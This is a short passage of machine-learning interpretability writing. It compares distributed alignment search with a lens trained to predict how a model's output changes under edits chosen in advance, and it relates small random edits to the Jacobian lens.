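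The limit on flexible maps is less of a problem for a lens. Distributed alignment search optimizes its edits to produce a desired answer, so it can find accidental ways of producing it. A lens could instead be trained to predict how the model responds to edits that researchers chose beforehand. If those edits were small and random, the best linear predictor of the change in output would be the average derivative, which is close to what the Jacobian lens already computes. Training on larger edits, such as values copied between ordinary texts, might give a different map, but the probe experiments do not show whether it would be better.
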